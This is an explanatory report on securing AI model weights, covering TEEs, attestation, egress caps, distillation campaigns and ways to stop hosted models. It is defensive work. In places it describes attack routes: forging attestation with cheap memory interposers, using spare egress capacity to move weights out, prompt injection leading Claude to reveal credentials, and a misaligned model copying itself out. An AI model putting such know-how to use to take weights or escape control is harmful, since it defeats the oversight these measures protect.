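In late 2025 a critic argued online that Anthropic was breaking this policy. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams and had made no exception for its cloud providers. But Claude ran in data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, and Microsoft had just become a third host. The critic argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's staff could reach the servers, change the access records and read the weights from memory. The critic put the chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at only about 6%, but Anthropic had promised protection against attackers with certain abilities, whether or not they were likely to attack.

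An Anthropic employee replied in the comments that the scenario was out of scope because the policy excluded sophisticated insiders. The employee argued that in security an insider is anyone with authorised access, including people at partner companies. The critic answered that everyone they had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The policy's wording supports the critic's reading, because Anthropic put its definitions of insiders in a footnote to the words "internal employees".

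The critic and the employee also read "access" differently. Under the policy, a sophisticated insider has access to "systems that process model weights". If that includes cloud staff, Anthropic would have excluded anyone who can get to the servers, a group the critic estimated at 2,000 to 3,000 people. The employee had taken it to mean only people authorised to access the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently. The employee later wrote that cloud staff who can reach the machines but aren't authorised to access the weights are in scope, and that Anthropic was, as far as the employee knew, highly protected against them.

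After that, the commenters mainly disagreed about whether such staff could succeed. A second Anthropic employee said ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment, but couldn't discuss particular partners. Another commenter pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that none of its staff can log in and read a customer's data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections. Nobody in the exchange cited a test of such an attack on the servers that run Claude, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic was keeping its promise.

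Other developers could avoid this problem by listing a cloud provider's technicians and executives as separate kinds of attacker and stating whether each is in scope.

### What developers promise in late 2026

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. It describes the original as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, the company should introduce stricter safeguards, including ones against theft. It had committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without them.

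Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, which Anthropic sets out in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, some of which outside reviewers examine. One reason for the change was that a company might be unable to reach the highest security levels alone, which fits RAND's view of SL5.

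Anthropic can revise a roadmap goal more easily than a condition for releasing a model. In April 2026, it announced that it had met two of its goals and replaced one of them with more detailed ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concludes that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, because Anthropic itself judges whether its safety arguments are good enough. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is more favourable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

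Both have a point. The earlier promise was stricter on paper, but the dispute over cloud staff showed that outsiders couldn't check whether Anthropic was keeping it. External review could help if the reviewers see enough of the security arrangements. Anthropic has slightly strengthened the provisions for external review since February. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's board, can now request a review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, otherwise keeps much the same structure.

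GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since 2023. RAND found in 2024 that companies often defined their levels by the attackers they wanted to stop, but hadn't yet published concrete plans for stopping them. A useful comparison of these frameworks would cover which attackers each company includes, whether its promises extend to copies held by partners, and what it has to do if its security falls short.

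The public record of thefts doesn't show how well these protections work. By 2024, RAND knew of one, or arguably two, leading models that had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. But many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most intrusions of this kind last for years before anyone discovers them. A developer could therefore fail to learn that a state had stolen its weights until long after the model was obsolete.

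### Why training techniques are harder to lock up

Narrow interfaces don't work for training techniques, because researchers have to know a technique to improve it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartmentalising this knowledge, so that each person learns only the parts they need for their own work.

The five proposed levels of security techniques match the five classes of attacker. The first two mostly extend ordinary company security. The third adds formal classification of secrets, separate networks and checks on insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. These measures would disrupt research far more than an interface in front of the weights, because researchers make progress partly by discussing results with colleagues in other teams.

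Whether the weights or the training techniques need more protection depends on the thief. A terrorist group with a few rented servers could run stolen weights but couldn't train a large model, so guarding the weights matters most against such groups. A rival company or a state with its own data centres could use stolen techniques to train a similar model, saving much of the cost of the experiments behind them. It could also apply the techniques to later models, while stolen weights become outdated as better models appear.

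## Running replicas that can be destroyed and replaced

Encrypting the stored weights doesn't protect our developer's 100 replicas, because each needs a readable copy in memory. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for large models.

Ordinary encryption protects weights at rest (in files) and in transit (over a network). Protecting weights in use, while a machine computes with them, requires confidential computing. The processor closes off part of the machine's memory, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that even the operating system and the machine's administrators can't read it.

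### How a replica gets the weights

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes a design for serving models from TEEs. A replica starts from an image, a file containing the inference program and the other software it needs. The image holds no weights or secrets, so all parties can inspect it, and the same image can load different models. The developer builds the image from reviewed code and signs it.

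The signature shows that the developer approved the image, but an intruder could still make the machine run something else. The hardware therefore takes a fingerprint of the software as it starts and signs a report of the result. This is attestation. A key service, which holds the decryption key for the weights, uses the report to decide whether to release the key:

1. The replica creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it.
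2. The replica sends the key service an attestation report that includes the public key.
3. The key service checks the hardware's signature and compares the fingerprints with its list of approved software.
4. If they match, the key service encrypts the weights' decryption key with the replica's public key and sends it back.
5. The replica decrypts the reply with its private key, which never leaves the TEE.

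Someone who intercepts the reply can't read it, and a machine running altered software gets no key.

The replica then copies the encrypted weights from the model store and decrypts them inside the TEE. On Nvidia's systems, the CPU (the server's main processor) encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU, and the GPU decrypts them into its own memory. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that the CPU needs a TEE just as the GPU does, because the inference program on the CPU handles readable weights and prompts.

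Attestation identifies the software but can't show that it is free of bugs. If a specially written request could make the inference program run an attacker's code, that code would run inside the TEE with the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend putting as little outside software in the image as possible. When the developer replaces a faulty image, it must also remove that image's fingerprint from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could start the old version, receive the key and then exploit the fault.

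### Who controls the key service

The easiest choice is the cloud provider's own key service, which may already be able to check attestation reports. But anyone who can edit its rules can give themselves the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and changes the rules to allow decryption, without having to break into a TEE. The provider could also bypass the rules, since it runs the service.

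A developer can avoid depending on the provider by running a key service on its own machines, but must then build the attestation checks correctly. It could also run the key service inside a TEE, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider necessary for RAND's two highest security levels. A key service in a TEE is harder to operate because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a restart could destroy the only copy of the key.

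For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline until a replica needs it. Whether this is practical depends on how often replicas start. If our developer's 800 GPUs failed at the same rate as those in Meta's Llama 3 run, an interruption would occur about every 2.6 days, and someone could connect the key service by hand each time. Connecting it by hand wouldn't work if the orchestrator also added and removed replicas throughout the day as demand changed.

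An unplanned outage of the key service doesn't affect replicas that are already running, but no replacement can load the weights until the outage ends. The developer therefore needs a second key service in another place, with equally strict rules.

### What the cloud operator can still see and do

In an ordinary hosted service, the company that owns the servers can read anything in their main memory. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, describes a confidential service in its *Security Model*, which lists three other parties that could normally read a customer's data: the operators of the serving software, the supplier of the model and Cohere itself. The service aims to keep all four from reading prompts and answers. It uses Intel's attestation service to check the machines, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*.

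The same hardware can hide the weights from the cloud operator. Contrary to some descriptions, the weights are not encrypted while in GPU memory, because the GPU needs readable data there to compute, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of Nvidia's H100 by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. Instead, the hardware blocks the host machine from reading that memory. The memory chips are also in the same package as the processor, where an intruder would have trouble reaching them. Nvidia's threat model excludes attackers who open the package.

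Gu and colleagues point out that confidential computing protects secrecy and integrity but doesn't prevent someone from interrupting the service, so the operator can still turn the machine off. This suits a design with disposable replicas. It also lets a cloud provider stop a replica without being able to read its contents.

Our example needs eight GPUs per replica, which was a problem for confidential computing until recently. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) listed confidential computing for single H100-generation and B200 GPUs, and a separate mode called Protected PCIe for groups of eight H100-generation GPUs. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had tested models on eight B200s with encrypted links between them (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). NVIDIA claims in *Confidential AI Solutions* that the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends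 the protection to a whole rack with almost no loss of speed.

### How much speed it costs

Measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that an H100 produced 4–8% less output in confidential mode, and that the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger loss on a rented H100 in Google's cloud. At a fixed rate of requests, the unprotected GPU produced 17.7% more text with a small model and 21.1% more with a larger one, which means confidential mode reduced output by 15% and 17%.

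| Study | Set-up | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, fixed request rate | 15–17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, adapted software | Usually under 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, adapted software, long answers | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, adapted software, short answers | About 14% |

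Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that software accounts for much of the variation. Each instruction from the CPU to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 without it. In a simple test program that sent 181 separate instructions for each step of output, a step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When the program recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as one instruction, the slowdown fell to 4%.

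The 34–39% loss had a related cause. The software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but confidential mode made the GPU wait for the copy to finish. Moving the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all of the delay. With eight GPUs, some loss remains because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted intermediate results.

Our developer's model is a mixture of experts on eight GPUs, so the last two rows are the closest match. If 100 unprotected replicas could just handle the load, a 3% loss would require 4 more and a 39% loss would require 64 more. Asad and Grunseid's employer, Confidential.ai, has a commercial interest in reporting small losses, as does NVIDIA, which claims up to 98% of unprotected speed. Wang and colleagues advise planning for 15–25% extra capacity on similar single-H100 systems, then testing with real traffic. Our developer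 should also run its own test, because answer length alone can change the result severalfold.

Loading the weights also takes longer with encryption. Asad and Grunseid report about 10 GB a second per GPU in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without encryption. Each GPU in our example has to load 131 GB, which would take 13 to 38 seconds instead of 2.5. The delay hardly matters for a replica that takes four minutes to start from nothing, but it matters more in a system like Ant Group's, which keeps idle models in main memory. If each GPU had to load our model from there 99 times a day, as often as in Shi and colleagues' replay, loading would take between 21 minutes and an hour a day.

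### Attacks on the hardware

Confidential computing is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to the memory of recent Intel and AMD servers. They extracted from a fully updated Intel server the secret key that its attestation reports depend on, which let them forge reports for unprotected machines. They also showed that a machine could present a report from another computer's Nvidia GPU as its own.

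In our developer's system, a forged report could cause the key service to release the key to an unprotected machine. The attacker might get the key needed to forge the report from a server of their own. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a machine is in a secure location, or accepting only specific processors known to be in one.

Intel (2025) responded that its technology isn't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says the company plans no fix. Customers therefore still have to trust whoever physically controls the servers.

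These results partly support the critic who doubted that Anthropic could protect Claude from its cloud providers' staff. They show that an attacker with physical access can defeat two widely used kinds of TEE at low cost. But the researchers didn't test Amazon's own design, and they had full control of their machines, whereas a technician in a guarded data centre would have to install the equipment without anyone noticing.

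Some attacks need no physical access. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies that found flaws in AMD's and Intel's CPU protections, and breaking them also exposes the GPU. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates, so the key service should refuse machines that haven't installed them. Nvidia's part of the system is harder to judge because much of its design is secret, so Gu and colleagues had to piece together how it works from patents, public code and experiments.

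### What to move off the replica

A replica is disposable only if everything it holds is stored elsewhere or can be rebuilt. For a simple chat service, this mostly means saving the conversation in a separate database. The KV cache can be lost with the replica, since another replica can rebuild it from the saved text.

Agents can lose more when a replica fails. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company learned this with Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers. The first version put an agent's harness, session and workspace in one container (an isolated package of programs on a server), so if the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic has since separated the three. The harness now writes every event to a log stored elsewhere, and if the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. If a workspace fails, the harness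 can have a new one set up from a standard recipe.

Like the log, an agent's notes and unfinished files need to be kept in outside storage, because a new workspace built from a recipe won't contain them. The harness should copy them there after each significant step.

Restarting from a log can cause a different error. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the harness crashes before recording it. Because the payment isn't in the log, the new harness sends it again. To prevent this, the harness can record each action before carrying it out and attach a unique number to it, so that the bank can recognise and reject the duplicate.

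Credentials should also stay outside the container where the agent's code runs. In Anthropic's first version, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the passwords and access tokens, so an attacker who hid instructions in a web page or document only had to persuade Claude to reveal the credentials. Now a separate program fetches the credential from a vault and contacts the outside service for the agent. The replicas that run the model also need credentials for the model store and the key service. Each of these should expire within minutes and work for only one replica, so that a copied credential soon becomes useless.

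### Removing a replica without leaving the weights behind

When an operator removes a healthy replica, the proxy first stops sending it requests and lets it finish the ones it has. The orchestrator then ends the program and cancels its credentials. A replica that crashes skips this shutdown, so the host machine has to clean up after it.

Each confidential virtual machine (a simulated computer that the CPU protects as a TEE) has its own temporary encryption key, so anything left in main memory is unreadable once the hardware discards the key. But weights in GPU memory are readable, so the host should reset the GPU and clear its memory before another job can use it. An instance in sleep mode still has a copy of the weights, so it doesn't count as removed.

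Local disks are easier to forget. Suppose our developer rents 20 extra servers for a busy week. To make restarts faster, the loading program saves the decrypted weights on each server's disk. When the week ends, the orchestrator removes the replicas and shows none left on those servers. But removing the replicas doesn't delete the saved files, which belong to the host, so the developer returns 20 servers to the provider with 1.05 TB of readable weights on each.

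The developer could have avoided this by saving only the encrypted file and decrypting it in the TEE at every start. The developer should also stop the operating system from writing memory to disk, which can happen when memory runs short or a program crashes. Scanning for very large files before a server goes back is a simple extra check, because a terabyte-sized file is easy to find.

Leftover encrypted files are much less dangerous than unencrypted ones, but the host should still delete them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can keep an encrypted copy for years in the hope of getting the key later. If every server uses the same encrypted file, a single leaked key would open all the leftover copies.

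### Keeping the logs that investigators need

Failures in Anthropic's first version of Managed Agents were also hard to investigate because the evidence was inside a container. When a session froze, engineers could see only a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network message and a dead container all looked the same. To learn more, they had to open a command line inside the container. Anthropic writes that because the container often held customers' data, the engineers essentially couldn't debug it. With the newer design, the log survives and engineers can reconstruct the whole run from it, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*.

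A security incident would be worse. Suppose one of the 100 replicas starts sending data to an unknown address at 2:00 and stops responding at 2:04. The orchestrator replaces it, as it would any failed replica, and the service recovers within minutes. If the replica copied its logs to central storage every five minutes, the last copy might date from 1:59. The security team would know something had happened but would have no record of which request caused it or how much data had left.

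Replicas should send each log entry, as they write it, to storage where they can add entries but can't change or delete them. An intruder who takes over a replica could still send false entries, so the network equipment and the key service should keep their own logs. Anthropic collects security events centrally and analyses them automatically.

Confidential computing makes logs kept outside a replica more important because it disables the debugging tools that an investigator would use to look inside the replica while it runs. But logs with full prompts would expose the data that confidential computing is meant to protect. A reasonable compromise is to log times, sizes, software versions and account numbers by default, and to encrypt any logged text with a key that only investigators can use.

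When a replica looks suspicious, the team may want to cut off its network connections and keep it running for a while instead of destroying it. The isolated replica still has a full copy of the weights, so the team should set a time to remove it.

### Where the replicas run

The same image can run in a developer's own data centre or on a customer's premises, but different people could copy the weights in each place.

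| Location | Who could copy the weights | Who could stop the replica |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | The developer's administrators and technicians | The developer |
| Partner cloud without TEEs | The same administrators, plus the provider's staff | The developer or the provider |
| Partner cloud with TEEs | Anyone who controls the key service, or has physical access and the skill to defeat the TEE | The developer or the provider |
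| Customer's site with TEEs | The customer, if it can defeat the TEE | The customer at any time, the developer usually only at the next restart |
| Users' devices | Any sufficiently skilled user | The user |

In its own data centre, a developer chooses the staff and controls the building, so it has the fewest outsiders to worry about. TEEs are still useful there because they stop a single administrator from reading the weights out of memory.

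On a partner cloud, the developer depends partly on the provider's promises. Anthropic requires partners to match its own security controls, including approval before anyone gets access to a model deployment, code review by more than one person, audit logs and simulated attacks. If the replicas run in TEEs and the provider doesn't control the key service, the provider's staff would need a physical attack or an unknown flaw to get the weights. Both companies can shut the replicas down, but if the relationship breaks down, the developer can be sure only that it can refuse new keys.

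Confidential computing is supposed to let a developer install a model at a customer's site without giving the customer the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes shipping the model as an encrypted package that can't be used until the destination passes attestation. But Chuang and colleagues' attack works best when the attacker has unlimited physical access to the machine, as the customer does. If a theft would seriously harm the developer, the developer should install the model only at sites whose owners it would trust with the weights.

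The developer is also less able to stop a replica at a customer's site. It can refuse the key at the next restart, but a replica that already has the weights can keep running for months. The developer could program the image to request permission every hour and shut down if it gets no reply. The customer's service would then fail whenever its internet connection did, which some customers wouldn't accept.

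Our example model is too large for a phone or laptop, but a derivative with 4 billion parameters would take up about 2 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The developer can encrypt the file and require the user to log in, but the device has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the user controls the device. If the model has millions of users, the developer should assume that someone will extract the weights and publish them. It should put a model on users' devices only if it would be willing to see the weights released.

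## Limiting how fast weights can leave

An intruder who gets past the access controls and finds readable weights still has to move them out. An egress limit slows this down by capping how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It works because a model is much larger than the text it produces. Our developer's weights take up 1.05 TB and a page of text takes up a few kilobytes, so the limit can allow a great many answers through and still make moving the weights slow.

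Copying a file over a network takes at least as long as the file's size divided by the connection's speed. Network speeds are usually in bits per second, and a 1.05 TB file is 8.4 trillion bits, so copying it at 100 gigabits per second takes at least 84 seconds.

Compressing the weights and hiding them in permitted output both reduce the margin a cap provides, so the table also gives times for a file a quarter of the size. A thief could realistically aim for that size, since the smallest version of Mistral Large 4 takes up 233 GB.

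| Speed of the connection | 1.05 TB | 262 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 84 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.3 hours | 35 minutes |
| 10 MB per second | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 12 days | 3 days |

At the two fastest speeds, the weights could be gone before anyone reads the alert, while at the two slowest, a security team has a reasonable chance of stopping the transfer.

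Egress limits don't protect small secrets such as decryption keys. They also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a pocket-sized drive can hold 1.05 TB.

### Anthropic's first limits

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025 as part of ASL-3. It called them experimental and their first version preliminary, though it considered most of the other controls it described standard practice at security-conscious companies. Anthropic didn't publish the caps, but it planned to lower them over time until an attacker would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed, even after taking over much of its other systems.

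Before engineers can limit how fast data leaves the protected systems, they have to find out which data leaves and why. Anthropic reported that this work had already helped it detect and respond to threats, which is plausible because a team can't recognise unusual traffic without knowing what is normal. Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation for air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. It thought it might eventually have to keep its weights on such a network.

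Anthropic's staff have since contributed to two other projects on egress limits: a draft security standard and a study of how to compress a model's answers.

### Weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for RAND's highest security level. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants AI developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The draft adds requirements to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST is preparing its own additions for AI systems, which will also cover model weights.

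The draft puts every system that needs direct access to the weights into a weight enclave, an isolated network inside a single building. Training, fine-tuning, serving and research on the model's inner workings take place there. The enclave is part of a larger protected network, which has no connection to the outside world either.

A control called SC-7(10) requires hardware that caps the data flowing out of each enclave. An intruder who takes over a server may be able to switch off a software limit, but can't make a slow physical link faster. The cap would also slow a model that tried to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as insider threats, although this version has no controls specifically for them.

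Developers have to choose carefully what goes inside the boundary. If our developer put a cap of 1 MB per second around the model store alone, each replica would need 12 days to load the weights, so the replicas have to be inside the boundary too. The inference engines used in reinforcement learning also have to be inside, because at 1 MB per second the trainer in *FlashNext-RL* would need three days to update its engines after each step.

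The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves in different buildings. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. Our developer could easily send its off-site backup this way, but training one model at several sites would become very difficult. At 2 bytes per parameter, one full set of gradients for our example is 2.1 TB and would take 24 days to send at 1 MB per second. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites might exchange updates once a day on physical drives. They leave open whether developers could instead make long-distance links secure enough to withstand attacks by states.

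The draft acknowledges that SC-7(10) works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. If it isn't, the developer needs other controls. The draft doesn't set a cap and lists the right threshold as an open question. It does suggest ways to reduce the output:

- removing the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer
- combining results before they leave the enclave
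- sending out only the plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside the enclave then carries out

These suggestions suit the draft's main intended user, a company whose models do AI research internally. The public can't reach anything on that company's protected network, whereas our developer has to send every answer to a customer. Even for internal use, developers are some way from meeting the standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, on the present path, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before developers reach SL5.

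### When ordinary output is as large as the weights

Suppose our developer's 100 replicas together produce a million tokens a second. At about 4 bytes of text per token, that is 4 MB a second, or 1.05 TB of ordinary answers in about three days. A cap that kept 1.05 TB from leaving within a month would block nine-tenths of the answers. Counting total bytes doesn't help either, because a theft spread over two weeks could look like a modest rise in demand.

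The cap also has to allow for the busiest hour. If traffic peaks at 4 MB a second but averages only 2, a 4 MB cap leaves an average of 2 MB a second unused. An attacker could use that capacity to move the weights out in six days without slowing down any customers.

Formatting can make the problem much worse, because many services send each token in its own message as soon as it is ready. If every message adds 100 bytes of formatting, the outflow rises from 4 to 104 MB a second, and a cap high enough to allow this would let the weights out in under three hours. The developer should therefore send plain text across the boundary and add the formatting on servers that hold no weights.

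### Caps for each machine and each kind of traffic

Each of the 100 replicas sends out only about 40 KB of text a second. If network hardware limits each one to 50 KB a second, an intruder who controls a single replica needs at least 243 days to copy the weights, even if that replica sends nothing else. Controlling all 100 cuts this to 2.4 days. The same flaw may give an intruder access to every replica, so a cap on each replica helps most when the developer catches an intrusion before it spreads.

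The developer can also separate the model's answers to users from all other outgoing data. The answers go through a proxy that accepts only text in a fixed format, up to a maximum length. Logs, measurements and administrators' sessions use a different connection with a much lower data cap.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends another rule for inference traffic, under which a message may leave an inference server only if it matches an incoming request. An intruder inside the network then can't start a transfer alone, because someone outside has to keep sending requests. The paper adds that the rule works best if the developer also monitors traffic and checks who its customers are.

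Logs can take up more outbound capacity than expected. If the average answer is 500 tokens long, our service handles 2,000 requests a second. With one 200-byte log entry per request, that produces 0.4 MB of logs a second, or 1.05 TB a month. The developer can avoid sending all of this out by keeping the log store inside the boundary, on separate machines from the replicas. Investigators can read the logs there, so only alerts and short summaries have to leave.

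Some very large transfers are legitimate, such as sending a new model to a partner's cloud. If the developer permanently raises the cap for them, it loses most of the protection. Treating each one as an exception would be safer: two people approve the transfer, the developer encrypts the file, the network allows only one destination, and the normal cap returns automatically.

### Setting the cap from the detection time

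An egress limit gives the security team time, so the right cap depends on how much time the team needs:

highest safe rate = file size ÷ (time to notice the transfer + time to stop it)

If our developer needs 24 hours to notice a transfer and 6 hours to stop it, the highest safe rate is 1.05 TB ÷ 30 hours, or 9.7 MB a second. For a file a quarter of the size, it is 2.4 MB a second. The developer should set the cap well below that, because part of a model may be useful to a thief and teams tend to overestimate how quickly they would react.

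In our example, the developer notices the transfer after 24 hours, but an intrusion can go unnoticed for years. A connection of 1 MB a second can carry 30 copies of the example's weights in a year. To stop an undetected thief from getting a full copy within a year, the developer would have to keep the total outflow below 33 KB a second, which is less than one replica sends out in normal use.

Thiergart and colleagues claim that a hardware cap on outgoing data can prevent theft even if nobody detects the attempt. That requires a cap so low that sending out the weights would take longer than the model stays worth stealing. Such a cap could leave enough bandwidth for a model that sends out a few research results each day, but not for our public service.

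A public service has to rely on detection, and it can improve its chances by comparing the number of tokens billed to each customer with the number of bytes its network equipment counts leaving. If the two agree to within 1%, at most 40 KB a second is unexplained, and the weights would take 304 days to leave at that rate. The counts have to come from systems that the replicas can't alter. The comparison also doesn't check what the answers contain.

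When the numbers stop matching, an automatic system can cut the outflow to a small fraction of normal until someone investigates. A false alarm then slows the service but doesn't stop it.

NIST control SC-7(10) also requires regular tests. For example, the team could create a 1.05 TB file of random numbers, try to send it out from a replica, and record how much gets through before the alarm goes off and before someone closes the connection. The developer can then replace the formula's assumed 24 and 6 hours with measured times.

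### Compressing answers to allow a lower cap

If the answers were smaller, the developer could lower the cap without turning customers away. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to compress the text. The basic method uses a small language model to predict each word and gives likely words shorter codes. The receiver needs the same small model to decode the text.

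Gzip, a common compression program, reduces most text to about a third of its size, while earlier work with language models reduced Wikipedia articles to about a tenth. Rinberg and colleagues halved the size of compressed answers by adapting the small model to particular subjects. When they asked for a more concise version of the answer before compressing it, the result was about 3% of the original size.

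For our service, compressing text to a tenth of its size would reduce the outflow from 4 to 0.4 MB a second. With a cap at that level, the weights would take at least 30 days to leave. Compression to 3%, with the cap lowered to match, would raise that minimum to 101 days. A server outside the boundary could expand the text, so customers wouldn't need new software. But the developer would have to run an extra model on both sides of the boundary for every answer. Making the answers more concise would also change their wording, which some customers wouldn't accept.

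The 10 bits in the study's title come from a more extreme method. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. The larger Opus answers each with a single bit, and Haiku revises its draft. The method corrected 23–72% of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve on easier tests, and 7–38% on harder ones.

Much of the improvement came from letting Haiku try again. On a set of school maths problems, Haiku corrected 23% of these errors with Opus's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. On harder competition problems, it did slightly better alone, correcting 11% compared with 7% with Opus's help. Ten bits are therefore a poor substitute for a full answer, and a developer who wants a lower cap soon would do better with ordinary compression.

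### Imitating a model through its answers

A competitor can copy many of a model's abilities without access to its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. An egress limit doesn't stop a competitor from doing this without permission, because the data leaves as ordinary answers to ordinary requests.

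| | Copying the weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way into the protected systems | Customer accounts |
| What leaves | The weights file | Answers to chosen questions |
| What the copier must supply | GPUs to run the model | Its own model, and GPUs to train it |
| Result | The same model | A different model with some of the same abilities |
| Main defences | Access controls, encryption, egress limits | Identity checks, limits on accounts, detection of suspicious patterns |

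Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns against Claude, which together involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all of them Chinese developers.

The campaigns mostly targeted Claude's coding, reasoning and tool use. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is valuable training material, and grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

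Anthropic didn't report how much text the three companies collected. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 128 GB, about an eighth the size of our example's weights. Our service sends out that much in nine hours, so an amount like this would be impossible to see in several weeks of its total traffic.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details of the requests and the infrastructure they used. In some cases, other firms had seen the same behaviour on their platforms. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations, which seems right because Anthropic hasn't released the underlying data. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and used the case to argue for export controls on AI chips. It claims the companies' rapid progress depended in significant part on American models, but gives no measurement of how much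 the campaigns contributed.

It is also unclear how dangerous a distilled copy would be. Anthropic warns that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that a model's refusals might make its dangerous abilities harder to copy, since a refusal contains little to learn from. A copy might therefore answer any request but know less about weapons than the original. A thief with the actual weights would have everything the original learned and could train away the refusals.

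To detect distillation, a developer has to look at many requests together. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless on its own but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic has built systems to recognise such patterns and shares what it finds with other developers and cloud providers. It has also tightened identity checks for the kinds of account that distillation campaigns used most.

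Limits on individual accounts are easy to get around. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. A limit therefore works only if the developer can tell which accounts belong together.

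## Stopping a model that the developer hosts

Banning an account is the narrowest way to stop a model, and it affects only whoever uses that account. If the model itself is misbehaving, or a government orders the developer to withdraw it, the developer needs wider measures. The developer should usually choose the narrowest measure that is sure to stop the harm, because wider ones interrupt more customers. When nobody knows how far the problem has spread, it's safer to start with a wide measure and then restore the service in parts.

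The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. It advised organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

### From one session to the whole service

| Measure, from narrow to wide | What it stops | What it leaves |
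|---|---|---|
| Cancel a request, session or account | One task or customer | All other users, and anyone who opens a new account |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Its access to email, code and servers | Access the agent has gained by other means |
| Cut the link between agents and the inference service | Agents' calls to the model | Chat users, and tools that are already running |
| Close the endpoint | All customers' requests | The developer's internal use |
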